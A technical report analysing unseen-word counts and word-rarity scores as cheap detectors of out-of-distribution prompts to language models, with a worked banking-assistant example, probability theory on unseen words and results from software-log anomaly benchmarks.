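# Unseen-word counts and word-rarity scores as detectors of out-of-distribution prompts to language models

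## What the two scores compute and which distribution they are compared with

A prompt is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not resemble the text a language model was trained on. In statistics, a distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. Models often answer OOD prompts incorrectly while sounding as confident as usual. An operator who detects such a prompt in time can have the model decline to answer, pass the prompt to a person or ask the user for more information.

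Many OOD detectors run their own neural network on every input. *Speed and Performance of Parserless and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* (Nyyssölä and Mäntylä, 2023) studies two simpler detectors from the analysis of software logs, the lines of text in which a program records its activity. One counts the terms in a new message that never occurred in earlier logs, and the other scores how rare the message's terms are. Both need little more than a table of word counts, so they take very little computation, and anyone can look up why a message scored high. Prompts are also short pieces of text, so the same two scores might flag those that fall outside a deployed model's training distribution.

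### Counting unseen words and averaging rarity

Both scores start from a reference corpus, the body of text whose words count as known. Write N for the number of words in it, V for the number of different words, and c(w) for the number of times the word w occurs. A word with c(w) = 0 is out-of-vocabulary (OOV). For a prompt of n words:

OOV count = number of words in the prompt with c(w) = 0

OOV rate = OOV count / n

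The rarity score puts a scale in place of this yes-or-no test. Each word gets a frequency f(w), and the negative logarithm of that frequency is small for common words and large for rare ones. The score is the average over the prompt:

rarity score = −(1/n) × [ln f(w₁) + ln f(w₂) + … + ln f(wₙ)]

The obvious choice for f(w) is c(w)/N, but then an unseen word has frequency zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common repair adds one to every count:

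f(w) = (c(w) + 1) / (N + V + 1)

The denominator grows by one for each known word, plus one for a single slot shared by all unseen words, so the frequencies still add up to 1.

Take a bank that keeps 9,000 words of past messages to its support assistant, with 999 different words among them, so that N + V + 1 = 10,000. The corpus is invented, and these are the counts that matter:

| Word | Count | −ln f |
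|---|---|---|
| my | 499 | 3.00 |
| I | 399 | 3.22 |
| card | 249 | 3.69 |
| is | 199 | 3.91 |
| should, with | 99 each | 4.61 |
| lost, job | 49 each | 5.30 |
| does | 39 | 5.52 |
| leave | 24 | 5.99 |
| stolen | 19 | 6.21 |
| freeze | 9 | 6.91 |
| any unseen word | 0 | 9.21 |

"Job" and "leave" are there for ordinary banking reasons. One customer loses a job and asks to pause loan payments, and another is moving abroad and asks whether to leave an account open. Now score three prompts, with one more everyday request for comparison:

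| Prompt | OOV count | OOV rate | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is my card lost | 0 | 0 | 3.97 |
| does apixaban interact with naproxen | 3 | 0.6 | 7.55 |
| should I leave my job | 0 | 0 | 4.42 |
| freeze my stolen card | 0 | 0 | 4.95 |

For the card prompt, the sum is 3.91 + 3.00 + 3.69 + 5.30 = 15.90, and dividing by four gives 3.97. The drug prompt, about a blood thinner and a painkiller, stands out on every measure, and any sensible threshold flags it. The job prompt is also unrelated to banking, but its OOV count is zero and its rarity score lies between those of two ordinary requests. A rarity threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the request to freeze a stolen card. No threshold avoids this problem, because the job prompt differs from banking requests in how its words combine, and both scores discard that information.

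### What the operator has to settle first

The rarity score depends heavily on how a program treats unseen words. Suppose the program skips any word missing from its fixed vocabulary. If the skipped words still count towards n, the drug prompt keeps only "does" and "with", and its score drops to (5.52 + 4.61) / 5 = 2.03. The strangest of the four prompts then looks the most ordinary. Dividing by the two known words instead gives 5.06, barely above the stolen-card prompt's score. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026), in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, suspect that some of their models do worse on clean training data because they have no way to handle unseen terms.

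Adding one to every count avoids this, and *SUBTLEX-UK* (2014), a database of word frequencies from British television subtitles, recommends it. But the value for an unseen word then depends on the size of the corpus. An unseen word gets a frequency of about 170 per billion in the database's count for a preschool channel, which has 5.8 million words, and about 73 per billion in its count for a channel aimed at primary-school children, which has 13.6 million. In the bank's case, a corpus ten times as large would raise the value of an unseen word from 9.21 to 11.51. A threshold tuned on one corpus therefore doesn't carry over to another. Add-one is also a crude guess at how common unseen words are, although zero is certainly wrong because, as Gale and Sampson point out, even a rare species missing from a sample has some positive frequency in the population.

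*Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same negative logarithms to sort training sentences from easy to hard, but sums them so that longer sentences count as harder. For OOD detection a sum would be a mistake, because ten words as ordinary as those of the card prompt add up to 39.7, more than the 37.8 of the drug prompt. Averaging removes that bias, but then a single unseen drug name in a message of a hundred everyday words hardly shifts the mean. The raw OOV count isn't diluted in this way, but it grows with length, as the sum does. Neither totals nor averages suit all prompts, and an operator whose messages vary widely in length probably wants to look at both the OOV count and the OOV rate.

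The unit can be something other than a word. Nyyssölä and colleagues also tried character trigrams, which are sequences of three characters, and event IDs, which are labels for whole log-line templates and have no obvious counterpart in free prose. "Apixaban" contains the trigrams "api", "pix", "ixa", "xab", "aba" and "ban". A bank's messages will surely contain "ban", from "bank", and very likely "api", from "capital" or "rapid", so the drug name becomes partly known. Trigrams make the scores less sensitive to typing errors, because "acount" shares most of its trigrams with "account". Another possible unit is the token, the piece of text that a language model reads. A subword tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, can build nearly any new word out of familiar pieces, so a count of unseen tokens will usually be zero.

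Normalisation decides which strings count as the same word. For their logs, Nyyssölä and colleagues lower-cased everything, replaced every numeral with 0 and collapsed runs of zeros, so that "Time 12:34:56" became "time 0:0:0". A bank needs something similar, or every new amount and reference number would count as an unseen word. Splitting only at spaces turns the last word of "is my card lost?" into "lost?", which the reference corpus may not contain. In the first count for *SUBTLEX-UK*, nearly a quarter of the distinct words contained a hyphen, and the compilers decided to split all of them at the hyphen.

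Contamination of the reference corpus hurts the OOV count much more than the rarity score. If a customer once typed the drug question into the bank's chat window and the message stayed in the archive, the OOV count for the same question falls from 3 to 0. The rarity score falls only from 7.55 to about 7.14, because a word with one occurrence is still very rare. Nyyssölä and colleagues warn that their OOV detector cannot work when the training vocabulary includes anomalies. To get a clean corpus, the bank would need someone to remove the off-topic messages, which is the task the detector was meant to do.

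The last step is to set the threshold. With labelled examples of good and bad prompts, an operator could search for the best value. Nyyssölä and colleagues did this for part of their evaluation but stressed that it is impossible without labels. An operator without labels can still score some ordinary prompts and set the threshold so that, say, 5% of them exceed it. These prompts must not be part of the reference corpus. Every word in the corpus counts as known, so its own messages always have an OOV count of zero and would make the threshold far too strict.

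### Outside which training distribution?

So far the reference has been the bank's own messages, most of which the bank's model never trained on. A deployed model usually goes through several stages of training, and "outside the training distribution" means something different for each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning then uses example prompts with good answers. Safety training adds harmful or borderline requests with the responses the developer wants. The prompts an application expects form a fourth distribution, which need not resemble any of these.

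A word can be unseen relative to one reference distribution and common in another. "Apixaban" and "naproxen" appear on many medical web pages, so neither is unseen relative to a web-scale pretraining corpus. Both may well be missing from a set of safety-training prompts about weapons and fraud, but so may "overdraft". Conversely, if the bank launches a savings account called Quillsaver, the name will be common in its traffic within weeks but absent from the pretraining text of a model that finished pretraining before the launch. The prompt "how do I close my Quillsaver" is then routine relative to the traffic but contains an unseen word relative to the pretraining text. Here the comparison with pretraining text is the useful one, because the model may well make something up about the product.

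The choice of reference depends on what the flag is for. A bank should compare prompts with its own traffic if it wants to keep its assistant on topic, but it needs a reference closer to the model's training data if it is worried about wrong answers. The job prompt, for example, is unlike the bank's traffic but similar to the thousands of pages of career advice the model was trained on.

Researchers have not always distinguished between these things. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, classified 619 experiments partly by the stages between which the data shifted. It found a relatively high and growing number of studies with an "assumed shift", where the experimenters claimed to test generalisation without checking how their test data related to the training data. These cases were concentrated among studies that test a pretrained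 model directly, as anyone who runs a commercial chatbot would have to. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise note that the usual division into training and test data may not apply to pretrained models. Some experimenters avoid the problem by building a model whose training they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, uses a small model that has seen only machine-written children's stories without typing errors, and then adds typing errors to the test stories. The researchers can therefore be nearly certain that the input is new to the model, which they couldn't be with a commercial model.

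Part of the reason is secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of how open AI developers are, lists training data among the subjects on which companies disclose least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* requires providers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of the content, which isn't enough to compute word frequencies. Many of these summaries are also missing. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, notes that OpenAI had published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. In practice, most operators have only their own traffic.

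Public prompts can stand in for the reference distribution. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) collects about 40,000 harmless prompts from three open instruction datasets and treats anything far from them as a potential threat. In-distribution here has a fifth meaning, "acceptable use", and the drug prompt should pass under it. It argues that adversarial prompts are OOD by definition because they must deviate from natural language. That seems too strong, because a person can ask for something dangerous in short, common words, and then the vocabulary does not show the deviation in the request.

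Any reference corpus becomes outdated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, points out that broad pretraining widens coverage, but prompt style, tools or safety policy can still change afterwards, and users adapt their prompts to the answers they get. A corpus of last year's messages, for example, doesn't reflect what customers have since learned about how to talk to the assistant.

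### Kinds of shift, and how to measure detection

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes background shift from semantic shift, a difference that matters a great deal for word counting. In a background shift, the domain, style or wording changes while the task and its categories stay the same. For example, film and book reviews praise things in similar terms, but film reviews use the word "movie" where book reviews use "book". In a semantic shift, what people ask or talk about changes, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Other researchers use the term "covariate shift" when the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, which roughly matches background shift. Xu and Ding reserve the term "OOD detection" for semantic shift alone.

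The bank can receive prompts with either a background shift or a semantic shift. A Scottish customer who types "lost ma caird" is making a very common request in unfamiliar wording, which is a pure background shift. Two of the three words are unseen, so the OOV rate is 0.67, and the rarity score is 7.91, higher than for the drug prompt. The job prompt is a semantic shift with no unusual vocabulary. Both scores respond to new wording, which only sometimes accompanies a new subject.

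Word counts also cannot detect shifts in which the words stay the same but their meaning changes. The 2022 review gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint when said about software but praise when said about mascara. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of distribution shift, mentions negative words that become approving slang.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution text, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the bank example, the drug and job prompts are OOD and the two card requests are in-distribution, which makes four pairs. The rarity score ranks three pairs correctly but scores the stolen-card request above the job prompt, so its AUROC is 0.75. The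 OOV count ranks two pairs correctly and ties on the other two, also giving 0.75.

Judging a detector at a particular threshold requires the false alarm rate, the share of in-distribution texts it flags, because AUROC doesn't measure performance at any single threshold. Papers often report this rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD texts. With a rarity threshold of 4.4, the bank catches both foreign prompts and flags one of its two ordinary requests, a false alarm rate of 50%. When foreign prompts are scarce, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than there are foreign prompts to find. If 50 prompts in 10,000 are OOD, a false alarm rate of 5% produces about 500 false alarms, or ten for every OOD prompt.

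This report compares the two scores with two methods that take more computation, perplexity and embedding distance. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so the rarity score is the logarithm of the perplexity of a model that ignores context. Word order doesn't affect the rarity score, so "lost my card is" scores the same as "is my card lost", but its perplexity under a language model is much higher. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents the meaning of a text, so that texts can be compared by distance. A good embedding model places "is my card lost" close to "I can't find my Visa", although the two share only the word "my". Ganguly and colleagues judge prompts by such distances, and an embedding at least has a chance of placing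 the job prompt far from a bank's traffic.

### One prompt or a month of prompts

A detector can use the same word counts to judge whether a single prompt is out-of-distribution or whether this month's prompts, taken together, differ from last year's. Ganguly and colleagues make the same distinction between classical statistical tests, which check whether two whole samples match, and their own task of judging each prompt, which they call harder.

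Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 prompts a month of about five words each. At the reference frequency, "job" should occur about 270 times. If one prompt in twenty becomes "should I leave my job", the word occurs about 760 times. The increase is easy to see in the monthly table, although none of the 500 new prompts crosses the threshold on its own. The monthly average of the rarity score would hardly move, since 4.42 is an unremarkable value, so the operator has to look at the individual words. By contrast, a single drug question among 10,000 prompts leaves every monthly figure practically unchanged. To have a chance of stopping the answer, the bank needs a score for that one prompt before the model replies.

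## What probability theory says unseen and rare words can reveal

An unseen word is evidence of an unusual prompt only if ordinary prompts seldom contain one. To interpret an OOV count, the bank needs to know how often its everyday messages use words that the reference corpus lacks, which it can estimate from the corpus alone.

### How often ordinary text contains an unseen word

Take one word out of the corpus at random and look for it in what remains. The search fails only if the corpus contained that word exactly once. If n₁ different words occur exactly once in a corpus of N words, the search fails with probability n₁/N, and the same fraction estimates how often the next word of similar text will be new:

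P(next word is unseen) ≈ n₁ / N

I. J. Good published this estimate and credited it to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park (Gale and Sampson, 1995, *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*). *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) is mainly about animal species but also applies the formula to text. One sample of American newspaper English was 43,989 words long and contained 6,001 different words, of which 2,976 occurred only once. By the formula, a foreigner who learned all 6,001 would still meet a new word about 6.7% of the time. For the nouns in an essay by Macaulay, the figure was 12.3%.

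Suppose that a reference corpus of 1,000,000 words contains 40,000 that occur once. The chance that the next word is new is then 4%. If words were independent of each other, a 50-word prompt would have no unseen words with probability 0.96⁵⁰ = 0.13, so about 87% of ordinary prompts would contain at least one. A program that fills in a closed set of message templates might produce a new word only 0.01% of the time, in which case 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its 50-word messages would contain one. Flagging every message with an unseen word is therefore sensible for the templates but useless for ordinary prompts. For 50-word prompts, the rule would have to require at least five unseen words to lower the false alarm rate to about 5%.

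Gale and Sampson warn that assuming words occur independently is usually wrong for language, though often harmless. It matters somewhat here, because a customer who mentions an unfamiliar product once will probably mention it again. This clustering lowers the share of prompts with at least one unseen word, but makes prompts with five unseen words more common than the calculation predicts.

The 4% estimate is precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/N and 0.6179/N. For a million words, the typical error is therefore at most 0.08 percentage points. That is small compared with 4%, but about eight times a rate of 0.01%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator can guarantee a small error relative to the rate itself.

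Good–Turing also shows that adding one to every count can give unseen words too little probability. In the bank's small corpus of 9,000 words, all unseen words together received a frequency of 1/10,000. If 360 of the corpus's words occurred once, the better estimate would be 4%, or 400 times as much. But the bank can't assign this 4% to the shared slot, because an unseen word would then score −ln 0.04 = 3.22, the same as "I". It has to divide the 4% among the individual unseen words, and Good–Turing doesn't give their number. When Efron and Thisted (1976) estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used, they could give only a lower bound, about 35,000 on top of the 31,534 in his works.

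### Why the vocabulary keeps growing

Collecting more text makes unseen words rarer, but slowly. Heaps' law, an empirical regularity, relates the number of different words V to the length of the corpus:

V ≈ k × Nᵇ

Stanford NLP's *Heaps' law* gives k ≈ 44 and b = 0.49 for a large collection of Reuters news articles. The fit is very close at one million words, where the predicted number of different words is 38,323 and the actual number is 38,365, according to a lecture from UNC Charlotte.

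The slope of this curve, b × V/N, is the rate at which new words appear. It is 1.9% after a million words and 0.18% after a hundred million, so a hundredfold larger corpus cuts the rate only about tenfold. With the larger corpus, 9% of ordinary 50-word prompts would still contain at least one unseen word, down from 61%, and few companies have a hundred million words of clean customer messages.

Heaps' law and Good–Turing both estimate the rate at which new words appear, so n₁ should be about b × V. With b near one half, about half of the different words in a corpus should occur only once. This is roughly true of the newspaper sample (2,976 of 6,001), Macaulay's nouns (990 of 2,048) and Shakespeare (14,376 of 31,534). By the same relation, the corpus with the 4% rate would have around 80,000 different words, twice as many as the Reuters articles. That is a lot for edited news but seems plausible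 for chat messages full of names and typing errors.

*Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) notes that the law typically holds over a few orders of magnitude and that vocabulary grows more slowly in very long texts. Still, *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages* (2012) finds no sign that vocabulary reaches a limit as databases get larger, based on Google's collection of word counts from books. In text generated from a closed set of templates, however, new words nearly stop once every template has appeared.

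These estimates assume that the next message comes from the same distribution as the corpus. When customers start asking about a new savings account, the true rate of unseen words will exceed n₁/N even though the messages are still about banking.

### What the rarity score measures on average

The context-free model behind the rarity score is called a unigram model, and the score is its loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) uses this loss to measure "vocabulary drift", calculated only on content words, such as nouns and verbs.

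Write P(w) for the frequency of word w in the reference and Q(w) for its frequency in some other stream of prompts. The expected rarity score of a word from Q splits into two terms:

−Σ Q(w) ln P(w) = −Σ Q(w) ln Q(w) + Σ Q(w) ln [Q(w)/P(w)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is large when the stream spreads over many words and zero when it repeats a single word. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the frequencies in Q depart from those in P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of frequencies are identical. Ordinary prompts have Q = P, so their expected score is H(P). OOD prompts therefore score higher on average only if

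KL(Q‖P) > H(P) − H(Q)

A detector of unfamiliar text ought to respond to the divergence alone, but the rarity score adds the entropy to it.

Some changes affect neither term. Suppose the reference consists of "freeze my card" and "close my account" in equal numbers, and customers switch to "freeze my account" and "close my card". Every word keeps its frequency, so the divergence is zero and the entropy stays the same. No amount of data would help, because even a month of word counts would look the same. A change to a single prompt can be even easier to miss. In the bank's corpus, "lost" and "job" have the same count, so swapping one for the other never changes the score.

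Because the scores ignore word order, they also can't distinguish "move money from savings to checking" from "move money from checking to savings." Chang and colleagues needed a separate measure for sentence structure, based on how well a model predicts each word's part of speech from the four before it.

### When strange text looks more ordinary than ordinary text

Entropy causes a worse problem, because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose a reference has 1,000 words, in which ten common words have a frequency of 5% each and the other 990 share the remaining half equally. A common word scores 3.00 and any other word 7.59, so ordinary text averages 5.29. If OOD text uses only the ten common words, each 10% of the time, its entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 and its divergence from the reference is ln 2 = 0.69, for a total of 3.00. The OOD text therefore scores as much more normal than ordinary text,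 even though its word frequencies are different. The same happens in the bank example, where "my card my card my card" scores 3.35 and "is my card lost" scores 3.97. Context doesn't necessarily help, since *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* found that repetition easily fools full language models too.

Researchers first found this paradox in image models. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like their training data. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, put the resulting AUROC below 0.1, far worse than guessing. The reversal occurred only when the unfamiliar images were simpler than the training images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based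 OOD Detection*, explained this with the decomposition above, which holds for words as well as for pixels. They also showed how an average failure can become a failure nearly every time. If OOD text looks more normal than in-distribution text by μ on average, and the difference between the two scores has variance σ², the ranking is wrong with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the example with ten common words, this probability is at least 98% for 50-word prompts.

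A rival explanation is that the models are badly fitted. If the two kinds of image never overlap, a perfect model would give the OOD images a probability of zero, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation. A better fit would do little to help word counting, because banking questions and other questions share most of their words, and the example with ten common words already used a perfect frequency table.

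Kim and Yoon corrected the ranking by adding random noise to each image, with more noise for images whose embeddings were less similar to those of the training set. This worked across ten pairs of datasets, and it worked about as well when the probability model received only the noise, so the embedding comparison must have supplied all the information about content. For prompts, this supports using embedding distance more than it supports improving the probability score.

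Likelihood ratios offer a repair that needs fewer resources, since a second word table adds almost no computation. The operator scores the prompt against a more general table R and subtracts that score from the first. The entropy cancels, leaving an expected difference of KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖R). Suppose, with invented general-English scores, that the words of "should I leave my job" average 6.0 under R, while those of "freeze my stolen card" average 8.8 because "freeze" and "stolen" are rare outside banking. Subtracting these from the banking scores gives 4.42 − 6.0 = −1.6 and 4.95 − 8.8 = −3.9, so the job prompt now looks less like banking than the card prompt. The result depends on R. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem expect the method to work when the general model fits the OOD data about as well as it fits the ordinary data, or better. The method still ignores word order.

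An operator could also flag unusually low scores, which would catch the repeated "my card". This is the idea behind typicality tests, which check whether a score resembles those of ordinary data instead of whether it is high. They still miss OOD text with an average score, such as the job prompt.

### Short prompts and large batches

The expected score describes a long stream of text, and a single prompt can land far from it. If the scores of individual words have standard deviation s, the average over n independent words has standard deviation s/√n. Take s = 2 and an OOD source whose words score 0.5 higher on average. With a normal approximation, which is rough for five words, the results are:

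| Words averaged | Standard deviation of the average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.09 | above 0.999 |

The same shift is nearly invisible in a five-word question and unmistakable in a hundred of them taken together.

Similarly, the OOV count improves with prompt length. Suppose 4% of words in ordinary prompts and 12% in OOD prompts are unseen. Among 50-word prompts, flagging those with at least five unseen words catches about 73% of the OOD prompts, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among five-word prompts, flagging those with at least one unseen word catches 47% of the OOD prompts but also flags 18% of ordinary ones, and requiring at least two catches only 11% of the OOD prompts. A prompt like the drug question, with three unseen words out of five, is still easy to catch, since fewer than one in a thousand ordinary five-word prompts would have so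 many.

Five hundred words from one customer provide less evidence than five hundred from a hundred customers, because the words of a long message share a topic and a writer. But pooling prompts shrinks the change in the average score when only some of them are OOD. If only 5% of the batch is OOD, the average moves by 0.025 instead of 0.5, and the operator needs 400 times as many words to see the change equally clearly. More text doesn't solve the entropy problem either. When OOD text scores lower than ordinary text on average, a longer sample only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

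Chang and colleagues provide some evidence for the difference between single texts and batches, although they predicted a model's mistakes rather than whether a text was OOD. In one test, they trained a model on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on fiction. A combination of vocabulary, structure and word-meaning measures was barely better than chance at predicting which individual examples the model would get right, with an AUROC of 0.532. Distances between embeddings from the trained model reached 0.702. But the combined measures predicted the model's overall accuracy on fiction to within 0.9 percentage points, while the embedding distances were off by 7.2. Vocabulary was only one part of the combination, so the rarity score can explain only part of this result.

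### Why no detector works for every shift

More elaborate detectors have blind spots as well. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) considered algorithms that train only on in-distribution data and have more than one rule to choose from for separating in-distribution from OOD inputs. They proved that no such algorithm can come close to the best detector available to it for every possible OOD distribution. The difficulty arises when both distributions can produce the same prompt. The best verdict then depends on how often each one does so, and the training data contain no information about the OOD side. The paper also contains a similar proof for AUROC.

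Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection can remain impossible even when the in-distribution and OOD inputs never overlap, the algorithm can use any rule, and there is no preset limit on how much data it collects. Any finite sample leaves gaps between the examples, and an input in one of those gaps might come from either distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, for example if OOD inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from in-distribution ones, or if the two distributions don't overlap and one has a sufficiently smooth density. Methods based on embedding distance rely on such a minimum distance.

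These positive results concern points in a continuous space, whereas the number of possible prompts is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens. For finite sets in which in-distribution and OOD inputs don't overlap, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable only if the detector can separate the two in practically every possible way. Word counts fail this condition because they can't distinguish "from savings to checking" from "from checking to savings", whatever the table of counts or threshold. A detector that meets the condition could memorise ordinary prompts, but it would need to have seen most of them word for word. Good's figures for chess suggest that this is unachievable. After 385 games, about a third of new games would still open with an unseen sequence of six moves, and prompts can vary far more than chess openings.

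Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". An operator who counts words therefore has to assume a particular kind of shift. The OOV count works only if OOD prompts contain unseen words at a rate well above n₁/N, and the rarity score works only if their divergence from the reference outweighs any shortfall in entropy. Garov and Chaudhuri find it plausible that detectors do well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have convenient properties. If so, a good result on one kind of text is weak evidence about another, especially when only the first has a nearly closed vocabulary.

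## Benchmarks on software logs

Software logs are close to a best case for counting words, because a programmer writes each message once, as a template with gaps for numbers and names, and the program repeats it thousands or millions of times. Several public log collections also have their faults labeled, so researchers can measure how well a detector finds them.

### How the two detectors work

Nyyssölä and Mäntylä built the Out-of-Vocabulary Detector and the Rarity Model as faster alternatives to established methods. The program first normalises each log line as described earlier, turning "symbol 11 over 20609 seconds" into "symbol 0 over 0 seconds". It then splits the line into words at the spaces, cuts it into character trigrams, or passes it to Drain, a parser that identifies the line's template and returns an event ID. A line reduced to an event ID is a single term, so its OOV count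 is 1 if the template is new and 0 otherwise.

The OOV detector uses a standard software component that learns the vocabulary of the reference corpus, then counts the known terms in each new message. The detector subtracts this number from the total number of terms to get the OOV count. The bank's drug prompt has five terms, two of them known, so its count would be 5 − 2 = 3. Subtracting totals can be hundreds of times faster than looking up every word separately. The detector uses the raw count and doesn't divide it by the message's length.

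The Rarity Model calculates the negative logarithm for each term of the reference corpus once and stores the results as a list. It turns a new message into a second list, with one weight per known term, then takes the dot product of the two lists and divides it by the number of terms in the message.

This differs from the rarity score defined earlier in two ways. The weights already favour rare terms, so rarity counts twice. More importantly, an unseen term has no entry in either list, so it adds nothing to the sum. This flaw made the drug prompt look like the most ordinary of the bank's four prompts.

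### Four datasets in 2023

The first study used four public datasets. BGL and Thunderbird come from supercomputers and have a label on every line. HDFS, from a distributed file system, and Hadoop, from a data-processing framework, have labels only for whole sequences of lines, so the program merged each sequence into one long message. The reference corpus was 5% of the data, or 50% for Hadoop, which has only 54 sequences. In one version of the experiment, Nyyssölä and Mäntylä used the labels to remove all anomalies from the reference corpus. The two detectors then had these AUROCs:

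| Detector and unit | BGL | Thunderbird | Hadoop | HDFS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOV, words | 0.777 | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.543 | 0.727 |
| OOV, trigrams | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.845 | 0.545 | 0.846 |
| OOV, event IDs | 0.995 | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.535 | 0.832 |
| Rarity, words | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.381 | 0.950 | 0.814 |
| Rarity, trigrams | 0.988 | 0.714 | 0.619 | 0.982 | 0.826 |
| Rarity, event IDs | 0.405 | 0.387 | 0.278 | 0.840 | 0.477 |

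The OOV detector with trigrams had the best average of any combination, 0.846, but its results ranged from almost perfect on the supercomputer logs to barely better than chance on HDFS. Nyyssölä and Mäntylä concluded that finding new terms is enough on BGL and Thunderbird, whereas anomalies in HDFS contain words that are rare but known. They also noticed that when one of their two detectors did relatively well, the other usually did relatively badly, which makes sense if the Rarity Model ignores exactly the terms that the OOV detector counts.

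The OOV detector did worse with words than with trigrams, probably because of file paths. A new path counts as an unseen word even in a harmless line, but most of its trigrams have been seen before. Web addresses, file names and order numbers would cause the same problem in prompts.

In the other version, Nyyssölä and Mäntylä left the anomalies in the reference corpus. They didn't run the OOV detector on this version. The Rarity Model's AUROC on Thunderbird, using words, fell from 0.967 to 0.217. A single stray message hardly changes a rarity score, but about 8% of Thunderbird's lines are anomalous, and a fault message that recurs that often is no longer rare. On HDFS, where only 3% of the sequences are anomalous, the Rarity Model reached 0.999. Isolation Forest had the best average AUROC on contaminated data, 0.829. This established method scores a message by how few random splits it takes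 to separate it from the rest.

The study also suggests a way to set a threshold without labels. On BGL, the number of lines at each rarity score fell steadily as the score rose, then jumped near 250. A threshold at that jump classified 95.7% of lines correctly, only slightly better than the 93% or so that a detector would get by flagging nothing. An operator could look for a similar jump in the scores of unlabelled prompts.

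### Seven datasets in 2026

Nyyssölä and colleagues later added three datasets. Spirit and Liberty come from supercomputers, and LO2Token comes from one service in a microservice system. The researchers also varied three binary choices: whether to remove anomalies from the reference corpus, whether to shuffle the data before splitting it, and whether to keep only the message text or the whole line, including its timestamp and other fields. With four detectors and three units, this gave 672 setups, and they ran each one five times.

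The OOV detector had the highest mean AUROC (0.662), followed by KMeans (0.649), the Rarity Model (0.598) and Isolation Forest (0.573). KMeans scores a message by its distance from the nearest cluster of reference messages. These averages include both good and bad setups, and the standard deviations, between 0.19 and 0.30, are much larger than the gaps between detectors. The Rarity Model ranked first and the OOV detector last by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies found.

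Half of the setups left anomalies in the reference corpus, and the OOV detector's AUROC in those setups was exactly 0.5. If it scored 0.5 in all of them, it must have averaged 0.824 with a clean corpus. Nyyssölä and colleagues expected the 0.5, reasoning that a vocabulary collected at random gives random results. This seems too pessimistic, because a fault that never occurred in the reference period would still introduce new words. Contamination should produce a range of scores, some of them above 0.5, so the exact value looks more like a default value than a measurement. Removing the anomalies raised the mean AUROC across all four detectors from 0.538 to 0.702.

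The choice of dataset mattered more than any other. In a regression estimating how much each detector gained or lost on each dataset, the OOV detector had large positive coefficients for Spirit (0.37) and Thunderbird (0.31), a smaller one for Liberty (0.15), and large negative ones for LO2Token (−0.29) and HDFS (−0.33). With a clean reference corpus, the OOV detector was nearly perfect on Liberty, where Isolation Forest did badly, apparently because it couldn't handle the many unseen terms.

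LO2Token shows how the OOV detector fails. Nyyssölä and colleagues found that the lines typical of a faulty run also occur in normal runs, only less often. The reference corpus therefore contains every word in those lines, however carefully the experimenters clean it. The detector misses the bank's job prompt for the same reason.

Most of the other detectors did worse than chance on Spirit when the reference corpus was not cleaned of anomalies. Two thirds of Spirit's lines are anomalous, so in an uncleaned corpus faults are common and normal lines are rare. A bank is unlikely to have this problem with its whole archive, but a burst of automated spam could have a similar effect on a small reference corpus.

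On Liberty, scores were unusually low on average in one setup with a clean corpus. That setup used only the message text and a chronological split, in which the whole reference corpus is older than the test data. A prompt filter that reads only the text and compares it with past traffic would work the same way, so Liberty's best results probably overstate what such a filter could do.

### Speed

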